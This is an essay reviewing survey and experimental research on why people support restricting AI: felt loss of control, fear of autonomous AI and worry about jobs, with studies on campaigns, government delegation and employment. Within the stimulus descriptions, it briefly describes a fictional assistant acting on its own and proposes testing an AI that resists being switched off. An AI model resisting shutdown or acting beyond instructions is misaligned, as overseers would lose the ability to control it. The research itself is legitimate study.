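In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured a feeling closer to loss of control in their experiment on campaign outreach in the United States and Britain. Participants named a political issue they cared about and imagined being contacted by a human or an AI chatbot from a campaign on the other side. The human or chatbot either offered information or openly tried to change their mind. Participants then rated statements such as "The outreach threatened my freedom to choose."

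Replacing the human with a chatbot raised this perceived threat only slightly, with a standardised effect of 0.11 in the United States and 0.17 in Britain. Trying to persuade people raised it far more, by 0.53 and 0.51. But the chatbot had a larger effect than persuasion on views about whether this was "not how campaigns should operate" (0.37 compared with 0.21 in the United States, and 0.36 compared with 0.28 in Britain). The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance, but the results were similar in both countries.

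Chatbots felt more threatening than humans when they were only giving information, but when they were trying to persuade, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected a persuasive chatbot to feel especially threatening. This evidence suggests that the use of AI in campaigns offends people's sense of what is proper more than it makes them feel less free.

The researchers didn't ask about a ban, though. Perceived threat to freedom in a single conversation is also much narrower than the feeling that AI is taking decisions out of people's hands. A person may be untroubled by a chatbot because they can ignore it, yet still feel powerless about AI at work.

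In this experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reused the statement about losing control over our lives, but as part of a scale of perceived AI risk, alongside statements about unemployment, military escalation and threats to humanity. The statement can reasonably belong to either scale, so the deception text behind the 2024 results may have made people see AI as more dangerous rather than feel less in control.

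### How far the results extend

Participants read only a few sentences, which Jungherr and colleagues point out may understate the effect of repeated, vivid exposure and of talking about it with friends. About a quarter of the people who read the deception text in the first experiment also failed to identify its subject afterwards, which would have diluted the effect. However, participants answered the questions soon after reading and nobody asked them again later, so the nine-point rise might have disappeared within days. For public opinion to change lastingly, the effect would have to persist or people would have to keep encountering new examples.

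Both 2024 experiments used volunteers from Prolific, so the percentages who supported a ban are poor estimates of national opinion. This applies especially to the second experiment, which lacked the quotas that researchers used to make the first sample resemble the electorate.

Many of the participants who read nothing had probably heard about AI deception already, so the experiments measure the effect of one more reminder. Jungherr and colleagues analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections and found that 64% discussed deception. In a March 2026 Marist poll, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. A text like the one from 2024 may now add little to what most of them already believe.

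Opinion has also shifted in other ways. In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support stopping AI, but by September 2026 Democrats were much more likely to think that AI was developing too fast. These are different questions, but the change makes it risky to assume that Democrats are still the ones whose views the deception text would change. Americans on Prolific also agreed more strongly in March 2026 than in June 2024 that we risk losing control over our lives, with the average rising from 4.4 to 4.8 out of 7. That increase is larger than the deception text's effect on the control scale, though the two surveys used different quotas and surrounding questions.

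### Whether a ban would be an overreaction

Jungherr and colleagues are concerned that a party can deceive voters with AI without becoming less popular, while the public directs its anger at the technology. They argue that a sweeping ban could hinder experimentation and delay harmless uses of AI without doing much to reduce the risk. A campaign willing to fake a video of its opponent could still use existing software, even if the development of new systems stopped.

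They nevertheless call the preference for safety rational, given the threats people perceive, and there is a good case for this. Voters would normally punish a dishonest party by voting against it. If party loyalty stops them, legal restrictions are one of the few remedies left. Someone who has just learned of an abuse that goes unpunished has a reason to want the tool restricted, even if they would prefer a more precise rule.

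Most people in the first experiment seemed to want rules more targeted than a ban. The deception text raised support for stricter oversight of AI in elections by 0.61 points, three times its effect on support for stricter AI regulation in general. Even after reading it, 62% did not agree to stop AI. Because the question was yes-or-no, people could not choose between a ban and targeted rules, and some of the 38% who agreed might have accepted the rules instead.

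American states have since adopted many such rules. FiftyPlusOne reports that at least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertisements, though often only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. Some of the laws cover more than deception. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites Wisconsin, which regulates AI-generated messages intended to influence an election whether or not they mislead anyone. The same paper presents evidence that campaigns are using more AI-generated content and not always disclosing it. If voters conclude that targeted rules don't work, a ban may seem less excessive to them. But the researchers caution against expecting such public pressure to change the law soon, and point to gun control, where legislators have failed to act despite strong and persistent public concern.

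## The British experiment on AI in government

Wuttke and two colleagues found that reading about AI in election campaigns changed people's sense of control only slightly. The change was much larger when they described AI in tax offices, welfare agencies and courts. They released the study on government as a working paper in May 2025, and nobody appears to have replicated it directly.

### Delegating to an agent that nobody can fully monitor

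The experiment rests on principal-agent theory, which describes what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully monitor. A minister who relies on a tax office is a principal, and so, ultimately, are the citizens the minister serves. Principals usually see only the results, while agents know more about the work. Human agents may use that advantage to shirk. Even without interests of its own, an AI system can produce output that differs from what the government wanted, because of biased training data or a badly specified goal.

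A more capable agent is more useful but harder to check or overrule. Wuttke and colleagues expect this trade-off to cause three problems when governments delegate to AI.

Assessability is whether anyone can work out how a system reaches its decisions. It is lacking if a welfare office's software rejects an applicant and the staff cannot say why because the manufacturer keeps the rules secret. Dependency is reliance on AI that a government can no longer reverse. For example, a tax authority that has laid off most of its auditors may have nobody left who can trace a systematic error in self-employed people's tax returns. Contestability is whether people can effectively challenge a decision. A defendant may have a formal right to appeal against the AI risk score that kept him in jail, but that right does little to help him if the appeal takes longer than the detention.

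Governments can run into all three problems without AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cites the British Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors wrongly pursued hundreds of sub-postmasters because faulty accounting software showed false shortfalls. *New development* (2026), another principal-agent analysis, argues that AI widens the information gap between principal and agent and creates new gaps in accountability.

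### What participants read and how they answered

The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, matching the population on sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three vignettes describing imagined situations, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each vignette. One version described human officials or judges doing the work. Another described AI doing it and listed benefits such as faster refunds. The other three repeated this favourable text and each added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

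After each vignette, participants rated two statements about loss of control, both beginning "In this country". One continued "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and the other "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". They also rated two statements about trust in government and said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the current amount.

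| Version | Trust in government (1–7) | Felt loss of control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, plus assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

AI that worked well raised trust by half a point but also raised perceived loss of control by 0.36 points. Adding any of the three problems raised perceived loss of control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level in the human version. The share of people above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale was 45.4% after the human version and 81.6% after the dependency version.

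Wuttke and colleagues compared every version with the human version, so their figures for the problem texts include the effect of AI itself. Comparing the problem texts with the favourable AI text isolates the effect of the added paragraph. By that comparison, the problems account for about 0.9 points of the 1.3-point rise in felt loss of control, and the use of AI, even when described favourably, accounts for the rest.

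The results were less consistent for welfare than for tax and bail. In the welfare vignettes, adding dependency or contestability did not lower trust significantly below its level in the human version, and the effect of the favourable AI text on felt loss of control narrowly missed significance. One reason may be that the human version described applicants waiting four to six weeks for urgently needed help, which set a low standard for AI to beat. Estimates for a single topic are also less precise than estimates for all three together.

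### From feeling less in control to wanting less AI

Between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI after reading about one of the problems. The paper's statistical models imply a share of about 17% among those who read the human version, and its overall totals imply roughly a quarter among those who read the favourable AI version.

The share wanting more AI fell from 45.4% after the human version to 23% after the favourable one. (The share above the midpoint on control is also 45.4%, which looks like a misprint, but both figures fit the study's other results.) Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI use described in the favourable text had largely met readers' demand, since people who imagine a tax office already using AI have less reason to ask for more. Unease may also have contributed, since the share wanting less AI rose.

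These results don't measure support for a ban. Someone who wants less AI after reading that a tax authority has dismissed its auditors may only want the auditors back, and could still be happy for companies to develop more powerful systems.

The experiment also leaves open whether feeling less in control made people want less AI. From the human version to the favourable AI version, felt loss of control rose by 0.36 points and the share wanting less AI rose by about 9 percentage points, or 25 percentage points for each point of felt loss of control. From the favourable version to the problem versions, the rate was about 46. If felt loss of control were the only cause and had a constant effect, the two rates should match. Reading about the problems may have added to the demand for less AI by raising fear of errors or lowering trust, or the favourable text may have limited that demand by raising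 trust.

### How far the vignettes produced the answers

The rise of about 1.3 points in felt loss of control is more than four times the effect of reading about AI deception in elections. The wording probably explains part of the difference. In the tax vignette about contestability, people read that "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and were then asked whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect their lives. The dependency version described a tax authority "at the mercy of the AI system", so agreeing that the government is losing control shows little more than that a person understood the text. The trust questions have a similar flaw. One asks whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and the favourable texts describe faster services.

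Participants also had to suppose, at the start of each vignette, that their own country's system worked as described, and the statements that followed were about "this country". Some people may have answered about the imagined Britain rather than the one they live in. If so, the results show how people would judge such a government, but not that reading the vignettes made them feel less in control of their lives.

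The human version was also slanted, describing officials who made careless mistakes and judges who ruled inconsistently out of fatigue or bias. Comparing AI with a government that worked badly probably exaggerated the gain in trust from AI. The slant is less of a problem for the result on control. Reading about unpredictable judges should, if anything, make people feel less in control, yet people who read the favourable AI text felt a greater loss of control.

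The three problems are hard to tell apart in the results. Before the main study, 301 other people read the same texts and rated a statement matched to each problem. The table shows how the average ratings for the other versions differed from those for the human version.

| Version | Government could not function without AI | Government decisions are hard to scrutinise | I could challenge an unfair decision |
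|---|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits | +0.81 | +0.36 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Plus dependency | +1.57 | +0.83 | −0.69 |
| Plus contestability | +1.31 | +0.92 | −0.90 |
| Plus assessability | +0.84 | +1.00 | −0.80 |

Each belief changed most among people who read the text about the matching problem, but the other two problem texts usually changed it nearly as much. The texts also overlap, since the contestability versions for tax and welfare mention staff cuts, for instance, and the dependency versions mention decisions that seem "non-transparent". Participants may have reacted to a general impression that the government had lost control. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on whether a government should start by explaining decisions, keeping expert staff or improving appeals.

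The experiment also had no version in which human officials were as opaque or hard to challenge as the AI. Many people would feel powerless before a benefits office that never explained its decisions, whether officials or AI made them. Without that comparison, the study cannot show how much of the reaction to the problem texts was to AI rather than to unaccountable government.

### Whether success leads to failure

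Wuttke and colleagues predict that AI in government could lead to "failure by success". At first, AI makes services faster and cheaper, people trust the government more, and officials give AI more to do. As its use spreads, agencies lose experienced staff, and decisions become harder to explain, reverse or appeal. People eventually notice these problems, feel they have lost control, and stop trusting the government.

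The experiment used people who read about benefits to represent the early stage and people who read about problems to represent the later one, rather than following the same people through the sequence. It therefore gives evidence about how Britons might react once they know about the problems, but not about whether the problems will develop or whether the public will notice them.

Drawing on the institutional history of Imperial China, Niu (2026) argues that AI in administration can make failures less visible and harder to contest, even when they are no less likely. Citizens could then lose control without noticing, so the backlash might never come.

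People do sometimes notice, though. The OECD describes a Dutch scandal in which a government system led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families, disproportionately those with dual nationalities or migrant backgrounds. In Amsterdam, critics objected to Smart Check, a pilot system that flagged welfare applications for investigation, and the city suspended it in 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). The system had disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to object. But Amsterdam's case is not failure by success, because the city stopped the system during a trial, before coming to depend on it.

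Personal experience may matter less than the theory implies. In *The Politics of Using AI in Policy Implementation*, Margalit and Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an AI "boss" that gave them tasks, and surveyed them three times. Having an AI boss affected how well people did the job but not what they thought about using AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change their views, even when it conflicted with their own experience. If the same is true of public services, a fast tax refund may win the government little lasting goodwill, and a backlash would depend more on news coverage than on people's own dealings with the state. But an AI that hands out paid tasks has much less power over someone than a court or a welfare agency does, so experience with those might matter more.

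The OECD's 2025 survey partly supports the idea that people see a trade-off between efficiency and control. On average across member countries, 43% were confident that AI would help governments tailor services to individual needs, but only 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, and 34% that governments would be open about how they use AI. The UK was among the most sceptical countries, with over 40% of people not confident of any of the six good outcomes in the survey. A British sample may therefore react more negatively to AI in government than people elsewhere would.

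The survey's results on familiarity are harder to reconcile with failure by success. About three in ten people who said they could explain AI to others were confident of at least five of the six outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those least familiar with it. If understanding AI mainly alerted people to its problems, the people most familiar with it should be the least optimistic. But people can know what AI is without knowing how their government uses it. Those who know most about AI also tend to have more education, which is itself associated with optimism.

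A direct test would follow the same people for several years while some agencies adopted AI and others did not. The theory predicts that where agencies adopted AI, trust would rise at first and then fall as AI took over more of the work, while people's sense of losing control would grow throughout.

### Whether safeguards would help

All the problem texts described agencies that had let things go wrong. No participant read about a tax authority that had kept enough auditors to check the AI, or a welfare office that gave reasons for its decisions and offered a quick appeal to a person. The results therefore show how people respond to problems that agencies have not fixed.

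To test safeguards, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to read about a problem alone and others to read about the same problem with a remedy. They would also need texts describing human officials with the same problem and remedy, to separate the effect of AI from that of poor administration. The texts should be about equally long and vivid, and researchers should check that participants believe the remedy would work. The survey would have to measure felt control as well as trust and acceptance, since the favourable AI text moved trust and felt control in different directions.

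No experiment seems to have had all these features, but *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) came closest. Its 1,462 participants were in the UK, and about half received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. They said whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide benefit claims, given various gains in speed and increases in wrongful rejections from using AI. Some also read that claimants could appeal to a human.

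The right of appeal made no significant difference to people's preferences, although they believed it existed. The estimated effect was 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07, so the study rules out all but a small benefit. The Max Planck Society, whose researchers worked on the study, reports that the information slightly increased trust in AI. People can prefer a human without feeling powerless, so an appeal might reassure them even if they would still rather deal with a public servant.

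Dong and colleagues also found that people slightly preferred the public servant even when the AI was equally fast and accurate. Universal Credit claimants were on average 5.7 points more averse to AI than other participants on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An average for the whole British public, like the one in the vignette experiment, may therefore understate the reaction of the people most affected by welfare software.

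Another British study, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), found that appeals do help. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of options at random to measure how much each one affects people's judgments. Participants judged AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. They were more willing to accept a system, and more likely to think its procedure fair, if it allowed appeals or was more transparent. Human involvement also tended to raise acceptance, but it did little to make up for defects such as inaccuracy.

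The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Horvath and colleagues asked people to judge AI systems with different features, while Dong and colleagues asked them to choose between AI and a person. Someone can prefer an AI system that allows appeals over one that doesn't and still want a human to decide. A wrongly refused parking permit also does much less harm than a wrongly refused benefit payment, so a right to appeal may reassure people more when the decision is about a permit.

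Limiting what AI decides may do more than allowing appeals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. The experiment measured legitimacy rather than felt control. A formal human role may also matter little if people learn that the official approves whatever the AI proposes, as in the vignettes on contestability.

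An experiment on a different subject suggests why announcing safeguards might not gain a government much support. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine that they worked for a company and had come to believe its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that safeguards against the AI's suffering were in place, some read that there were none, and some read nothing about safeguards. Reading that there were none lowered support by about 0.90 points compared with reading nothing, but reading that there were safeguards made no difference. People may assume that basic protections exist until they hear otherwise. If they assume the same about government, a right of appeal would do little for those who had never worried about AI decisions, as Dong and colleagues found, but might still reassure people who had just read that they could not challenge one. Even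 then, a right of appeal gives people no say in whether the agency should use AI at all.

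## Fear of autonomous AI and worry about jobs as competing explanations

People can want AI stopped because they fear that autonomous AI will hurt people or that AI will put people out of work, even if they don't feel powerless. The experiments on elections and government can't rule out either motive, because a text about fake videos or dismissed tax auditors may make AI seem dangerous or bad for jobs as well as hard to control. Other researchers have studied the two fears more directly but rarely measured perceived loss of control at the same time.

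### Perceived danger and support for bans

In a 2023 American survey, the belief that AI is dangerous predicted support for restriction better than anything else the researchers measured. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023. People rated four statements about risk on a seven-point scale: that AI may harm them personally, that it may harm people in the United States, that it may harm future generations, and that it is likely to cause human extinction.

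They also rated three statements about slowing AI and three about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI (AI that can feel).

The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly perceived risk predicts support for slowing AI and for bans among people alike in trust, age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI. People who rated the risk one standard deviation higher (1.6 scale points) typically scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI (0.49 standard deviations) and 1.0 point higher on support for bans (0.59 standard deviations). Demographic traits and exposure to AI together explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 28% for slowing and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

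The results on trust are less straightforward. In the table, "alone" is the simple correlation between a belief and support for restriction, and "others equal" is the estimate from the full regression.

| Belief | Slowing AI, alone | Slowing AI, others equal | Bans, alone | Bans, others equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
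| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in governments, one question | −0.28 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Trust in governments and their power to regulate, three questions | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more in favour of regulation, but only after controlling for trust in AI and in AI companies. Without those controls, people who trust governments more tend to support restriction less, because they also tend to trust companies and AI more.

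The three-question version adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which measure something closer to collective agency than to trust. This version predicts support better than the single question does when other beliefs are held constant. That is mild evidence that people favour restriction more when they think a government could carry it out, and it fits poorly with the idea that powerlessness itself makes people want a ban.

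No scale in the study measured felt loss of control. The closest question was whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it, which the researchers averaged with other questions into a scale of trust in companies. That scale no longer predicted support for bans once the regression included perceived risk. Doubts about whether companies can control AI may therefore increase support for bans mainly by making AI seem dangerous. But the scale also includes whether companies put safety before profit, so the result could instead reflect a belief that companies are greedy.

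The risk statements have a similar problem, because only the one about extinction describes a catastrophe. A translator who expects to lose her clients to AI could truthfully agree that AI may harm her personally, and her worry about work would then count as perceived risk in the regression. The 0.59 therefore can't be attributed to fear of autonomous machines alone.

### What the correlation leaves open

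As with felt loss of control, the correlation doesn't show that the belief causes the support. Someone who already wants a ban, perhaps because a company trained its software on their paintings without asking, may find warnings of danger more convincing. A general dislike of AI may also cause both opinions. Bullock and colleagues measured all the opinions in a single survey, so they can't tell which came first, and they call for experiments.

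Acquiescence bias could also strengthen the correlation, and the AIMS survey provides a clear example of it. In the survey, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% of all respondents agreed with a statement opposing such regulation. At least 8% must therefore have agreed with both.

On the seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.90 for the statement in favor of slowing AI and 3.40 for the opposing one. If respondents had answered consistently, the second average would have been 3.10. If a tendency to agree raised both averages equally, true support was about 4.75, still well above the midpoint of 4. This tendency, or careless reading, which could look the same, seems to have exaggerated support for slowing AI but not created it.

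The effect on the regression may be larger, because agreeing with any of the four risk statements or three ban statements is the answer critical of AI. One of the three statements about slowing AI opposes slowing it, and the researchers reversed its scores before averaging, so some of the bias cancels out. This could be one reason perceived risk predicts support for bans better than support for slowing. Another is that extinction is a more natural reason to ban superhuman AI than to slow AI in general.

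### An assistant that changes its own goals

To find out whether fear of autonomous AI causes support for bans, researchers have to change how afraid people are. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that came close to this, with 2,702 Americans on Prolific. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In one version, Corion could do nothing until someone switched it on. In the autonomous version, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Other versions described it as sentient or not sentient. Participants then rated how harmful AI may be and said whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

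Participants clearly noticed the difference between the descriptions. In the first experiment, they rated Corion's autonomy at an average of 12 out of 100 in the dependent version and 75 in the autonomous one. The table gives the standardised effects on opinions about AI in general. The effects for the last two experiments are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
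|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | no significant effect | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | not tested | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no significant effect | no significant effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI as slightly more harmful in every experiment, but it never detectably increased their support for bans. Reading about a sentient AI raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next, and had no effect in the last. The researchers suggest that news about AI or the labelling of the descriptions may explain the reversal. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since the experiment that found no effect was the largest.

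The results on autonomy leave open whether fear of AI leads people to support bans. In the largest experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by only 0.11 standard deviations, and perceived harm had a correlation of 0.58 with support for bans. Even if that whole correlation were causal, the indirect effect of autonomy on support would be 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The margin of error was about 0.10, so the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size. It does show that describing one AI as autonomous has at most a small effect on support for bans.

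The bans also matched the story poorly. They included bans on developing AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, and becoming wary of autonomous office software gives a person no particular reason to want those. The story also gave readers little reason to fear Corion. Every participant read that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and people who read the autonomous version became more inclined to think that AIs deserve respectful treatment. Sympathy may have offset some of the fear. A stronger test would describe an AI that resisted its owner's attempts to switch it off, then ask about a ban on such systems.

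### Human-like language and loss of human control

Hou and colleagues tested whether the way people write about AI makes it seem more out of control. Besides the 97 people who read about catastrophic risks, 718 read articles explaining either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half the articles described AI in human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the rest described "the mechanisms behind them".

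Human-like language made little or no difference to whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. The combined results favoured no effect, while those for language models alone were inconclusive. Reading such language for an hour or less did not cause the alarm that critics worry about, though repeated exposure over years might.

The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more. Agreement with the statements about loss of control fell in every group because the later statements were more extreme, but the size of the fall varied. On a five-point scale, it was about 0.7 points among people who read about recommendation systems, 0.3 to 0.4 for language models, and only 0.14 for catastrophic risks. All the groups rated the same statements, so these gaps suggest that reading about more powerful or dangerous AI leaves people more worried about losing control of it. This evidence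 is only suggestive, because the researchers focused on other comparisons.

They also didn't ask about restricting AI. Together, the two sets of experiments show that a text can make people somewhat more fearful of AI, but neither shows that the fear makes them want to stop AI.

### Worry about jobs

Fear of unemployment seems to be more common than fear of autonomous machines. In her essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, the pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson found that voters worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. This is evidence against technical loss of control as the main public concern, but weaker evidence against perceived loss of control, which people may blame on executives rather than on software.

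*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), reports the largest experiment on the subject. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among those who read no political text, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

The other participants read a statement by a fictional politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. This version raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. An optimistic version lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4.0 points.

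This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it concerns support for intervention, not for a ban. The policy options included retraining, a higher minimum wage, stronger regulation and a tax on robots, but no pause or prohibition. Support for stronger regulation and breaking up large technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Only support for the robot tax, which would discourage automation without forbidding it, differed clearly between readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements. Since the pessimistic politician also promised to act, some readers may have been endorsing the promise rather than reacting to the forecast.

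The pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition about AI. About 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only around 3% did so on the petition website. The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The US presidential election and the collapse of the German government happened between the two surveys, but an effect that disappears in two months would do little to sustain a movement.

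Reading the statements also did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues take this to mean that people worry more about jobs across society than about their own. Similarly, people in the AIMS survey rated AI as more likely to harm the country and future generations than to harm them personally. If a feeling of lost control causes this worry, it would have to be more about the public's control over the economy than about people's control over their own careers.

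A more personal threat may have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking job worry with support for restriction, although an automation tax is much milder than a ban.

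### Prices, retraining and rival kinds of job loss

People don't seem to care more about AI's effect on jobs than about its effect on prices, as they should if job losses were their main objection to it. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Participants judged scenarios in which companies either adopted generative AI or moved work abroad, with varying effects on jobs and prices. Changes in prices affected their judgments at least as much as changes in employment.

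This is also hard to explain by a perceived loss of control, because cheaper groceries don't give people more say over AI. It suggests that many people judge AI as they would any other economic change, by what they gain and lose from it.

People, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring. If replacement by a machine were uniquely disturbing, they should have preferred offshoring. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machines, because offshoring also gives distant people control over decisions about work, and some of the dislike of it is probably economic nationalism.

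When the researchers asked what governments should do about AI-related job losses, retraining was by far the most popular answer among supporters of all parties, according to Northeastern University, where Magistro works. Retraining helps people adapt to AI rather than stopping it. The most worried people appear to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. In a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues identified a substantial group who expect AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills rather than complement them, and these beliefs predicted that preference.

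The public as a whole and its most worried members may therefore favor different policies. Funding training courses would please the most voters, but a politician looking for committed supporters of a slowdown would find more of them among people who think AI will make everyone poorer. These beliefs already divide along party lines, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, so some people may be adopting their party's view of AI and jobs rather than reasoning from their own situation.

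### Whether job worry is a form of lost control

Losing a job can mean losing control over one's life. Imagine that an employer replaces two bookkeepers with AI and gives them the same severance pay. The first had no say and learned of the change from an email. The second belongs to a union that negotiated the change and voted for it. If worry about jobs is really about control, the first bookkeeper should be much more likely than the second to want AI restricted. If it is about income, they should feel much the same.

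No study has made this comparison, but *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) offers some clues about what people think they would lose. Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Workers were asked what share of their current salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. About 75% said they would quit for their full salary or less, while 20% said they would refuse even 120% of it.

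So most workers could accept losing their job if their income were safe. But the offer was voluntary, and someone who would happily take the money and leave might resent receiving the same amount after an employer had replaced her. The difference between the two reactions would measure how much having the choice matters.

People also value more than pay in their jobs. Jacobs sorted workers by what mattered most to them and found that 26% put pay and benefits first. For 33% it was purpose, learning or contributing to society, for 23% community, and for 17% status. American workers were the most focused on pay, at 38%. Government payments can't replace friends at work or pride in a craft, which could make some people prefer preventing job losses to compensating for them. But these losses are different from a loss of control. A nurse, for example, may grieve for a job she loved without feeling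 that anyone took a decision away from her.

Jacobs also asked British workers whether the economic and political system is "rigged" for the rich and powerful, which is close to asking about a collective loss of control. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more inclined to agree, but those who thought AI was likely to replace their own job were not. This supports a link between job worry and political powerlessness, but only when people expect real harm. Many people who expect AI to replace their job don't expect such harm. Among those who most valued something other than pay, between 44% and 54%, depending on what they valued, expected AI to have a positive effect on the availability of work in their industry.

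Jacobs stresses that the link is only a correlation. People who think the system is rigged may expect AI to turn out badly for workers because they expect most things to. None of the political measures in the study concerns restricting AI, so it can't show whether people with both worries are more likely to want a ban.

On this evidence, job worry overlaps with felt loss of control but is not just a form of it. The interest in prices and the popularity of retraining suggest that many people have an ordinary economic concern, which a government could address while AI development continued. Others resent a system they see as rigged, which suggests that they also object to who makes the decisions. Job worry has better experimental support as a cause of demand for government action in general, but neither has been shown to cause support for a ban.

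### What data would separate the explanations

An experiment could build on the bookkeeper example by randomly assigning people to read about a company where AI either does or doesn't replace staff, and where the staff have either a binding vote on its use or no say. The table shows where each explanation predicts high support for restricting AI.

| Scenario | Job worry alone | Lack of control alone | Lack of control over one's job |
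|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost, no say | high | high | high |
| Jobs lost, staff voted for it | high | low | low |
| Jobs kept, no say | low | high | low |
| Jobs kept, staff voted for it | low | low | low |

Job worry is a rival to the control explanation in the first column but a form of it in the last, where job losses matter only when workers have no say in them. Real results would not divide so neatly into "high" and "low", and a vote might also lead people to assume the job losses are fair or unavoidable. The researchers could test fear of autonomous AI at the same time by also varying whether the system sometimes ignores instructions.

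Participants would then need to answer separate questions about danger, jobs and control, with some statements reversed to reduce acquiescence bias. They should also choose among specific policies, such as retraining, a tax on automation, a two-year pause and a permanent ban. Otherwise, researchers could again mistake wanting help with job losses for wanting to stop AI.

Putting all three worries into one regression could hide the effect of job worry. If fear for jobs makes people feel powerless, and feeling powerless makes them favour a ban, then comparing people who feel equally powerless would remove the effect that job worry has through powerlessness. Following the same people over time would help, because it could show which worry grew first. *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a project that the Russell Sage Foundation is funding, will survey 2,000 people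 in each of four waves over 18 months about AI's effects on jobs, wages and prices. If it interviewed the same people each time and also asked about their sense of control and their support for a specific restriction, researchers could see whether people who start to fear for jobs go on to feel less in control and then to support the restriction.

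## Whether threatened control leads to nationalist AI policy

People who feel powerless over AI may want their country to win the race to build it rather than ban it. Group-based control theory allows for either reaction, because a nation could show that it can act by winning the race or by banning AI.

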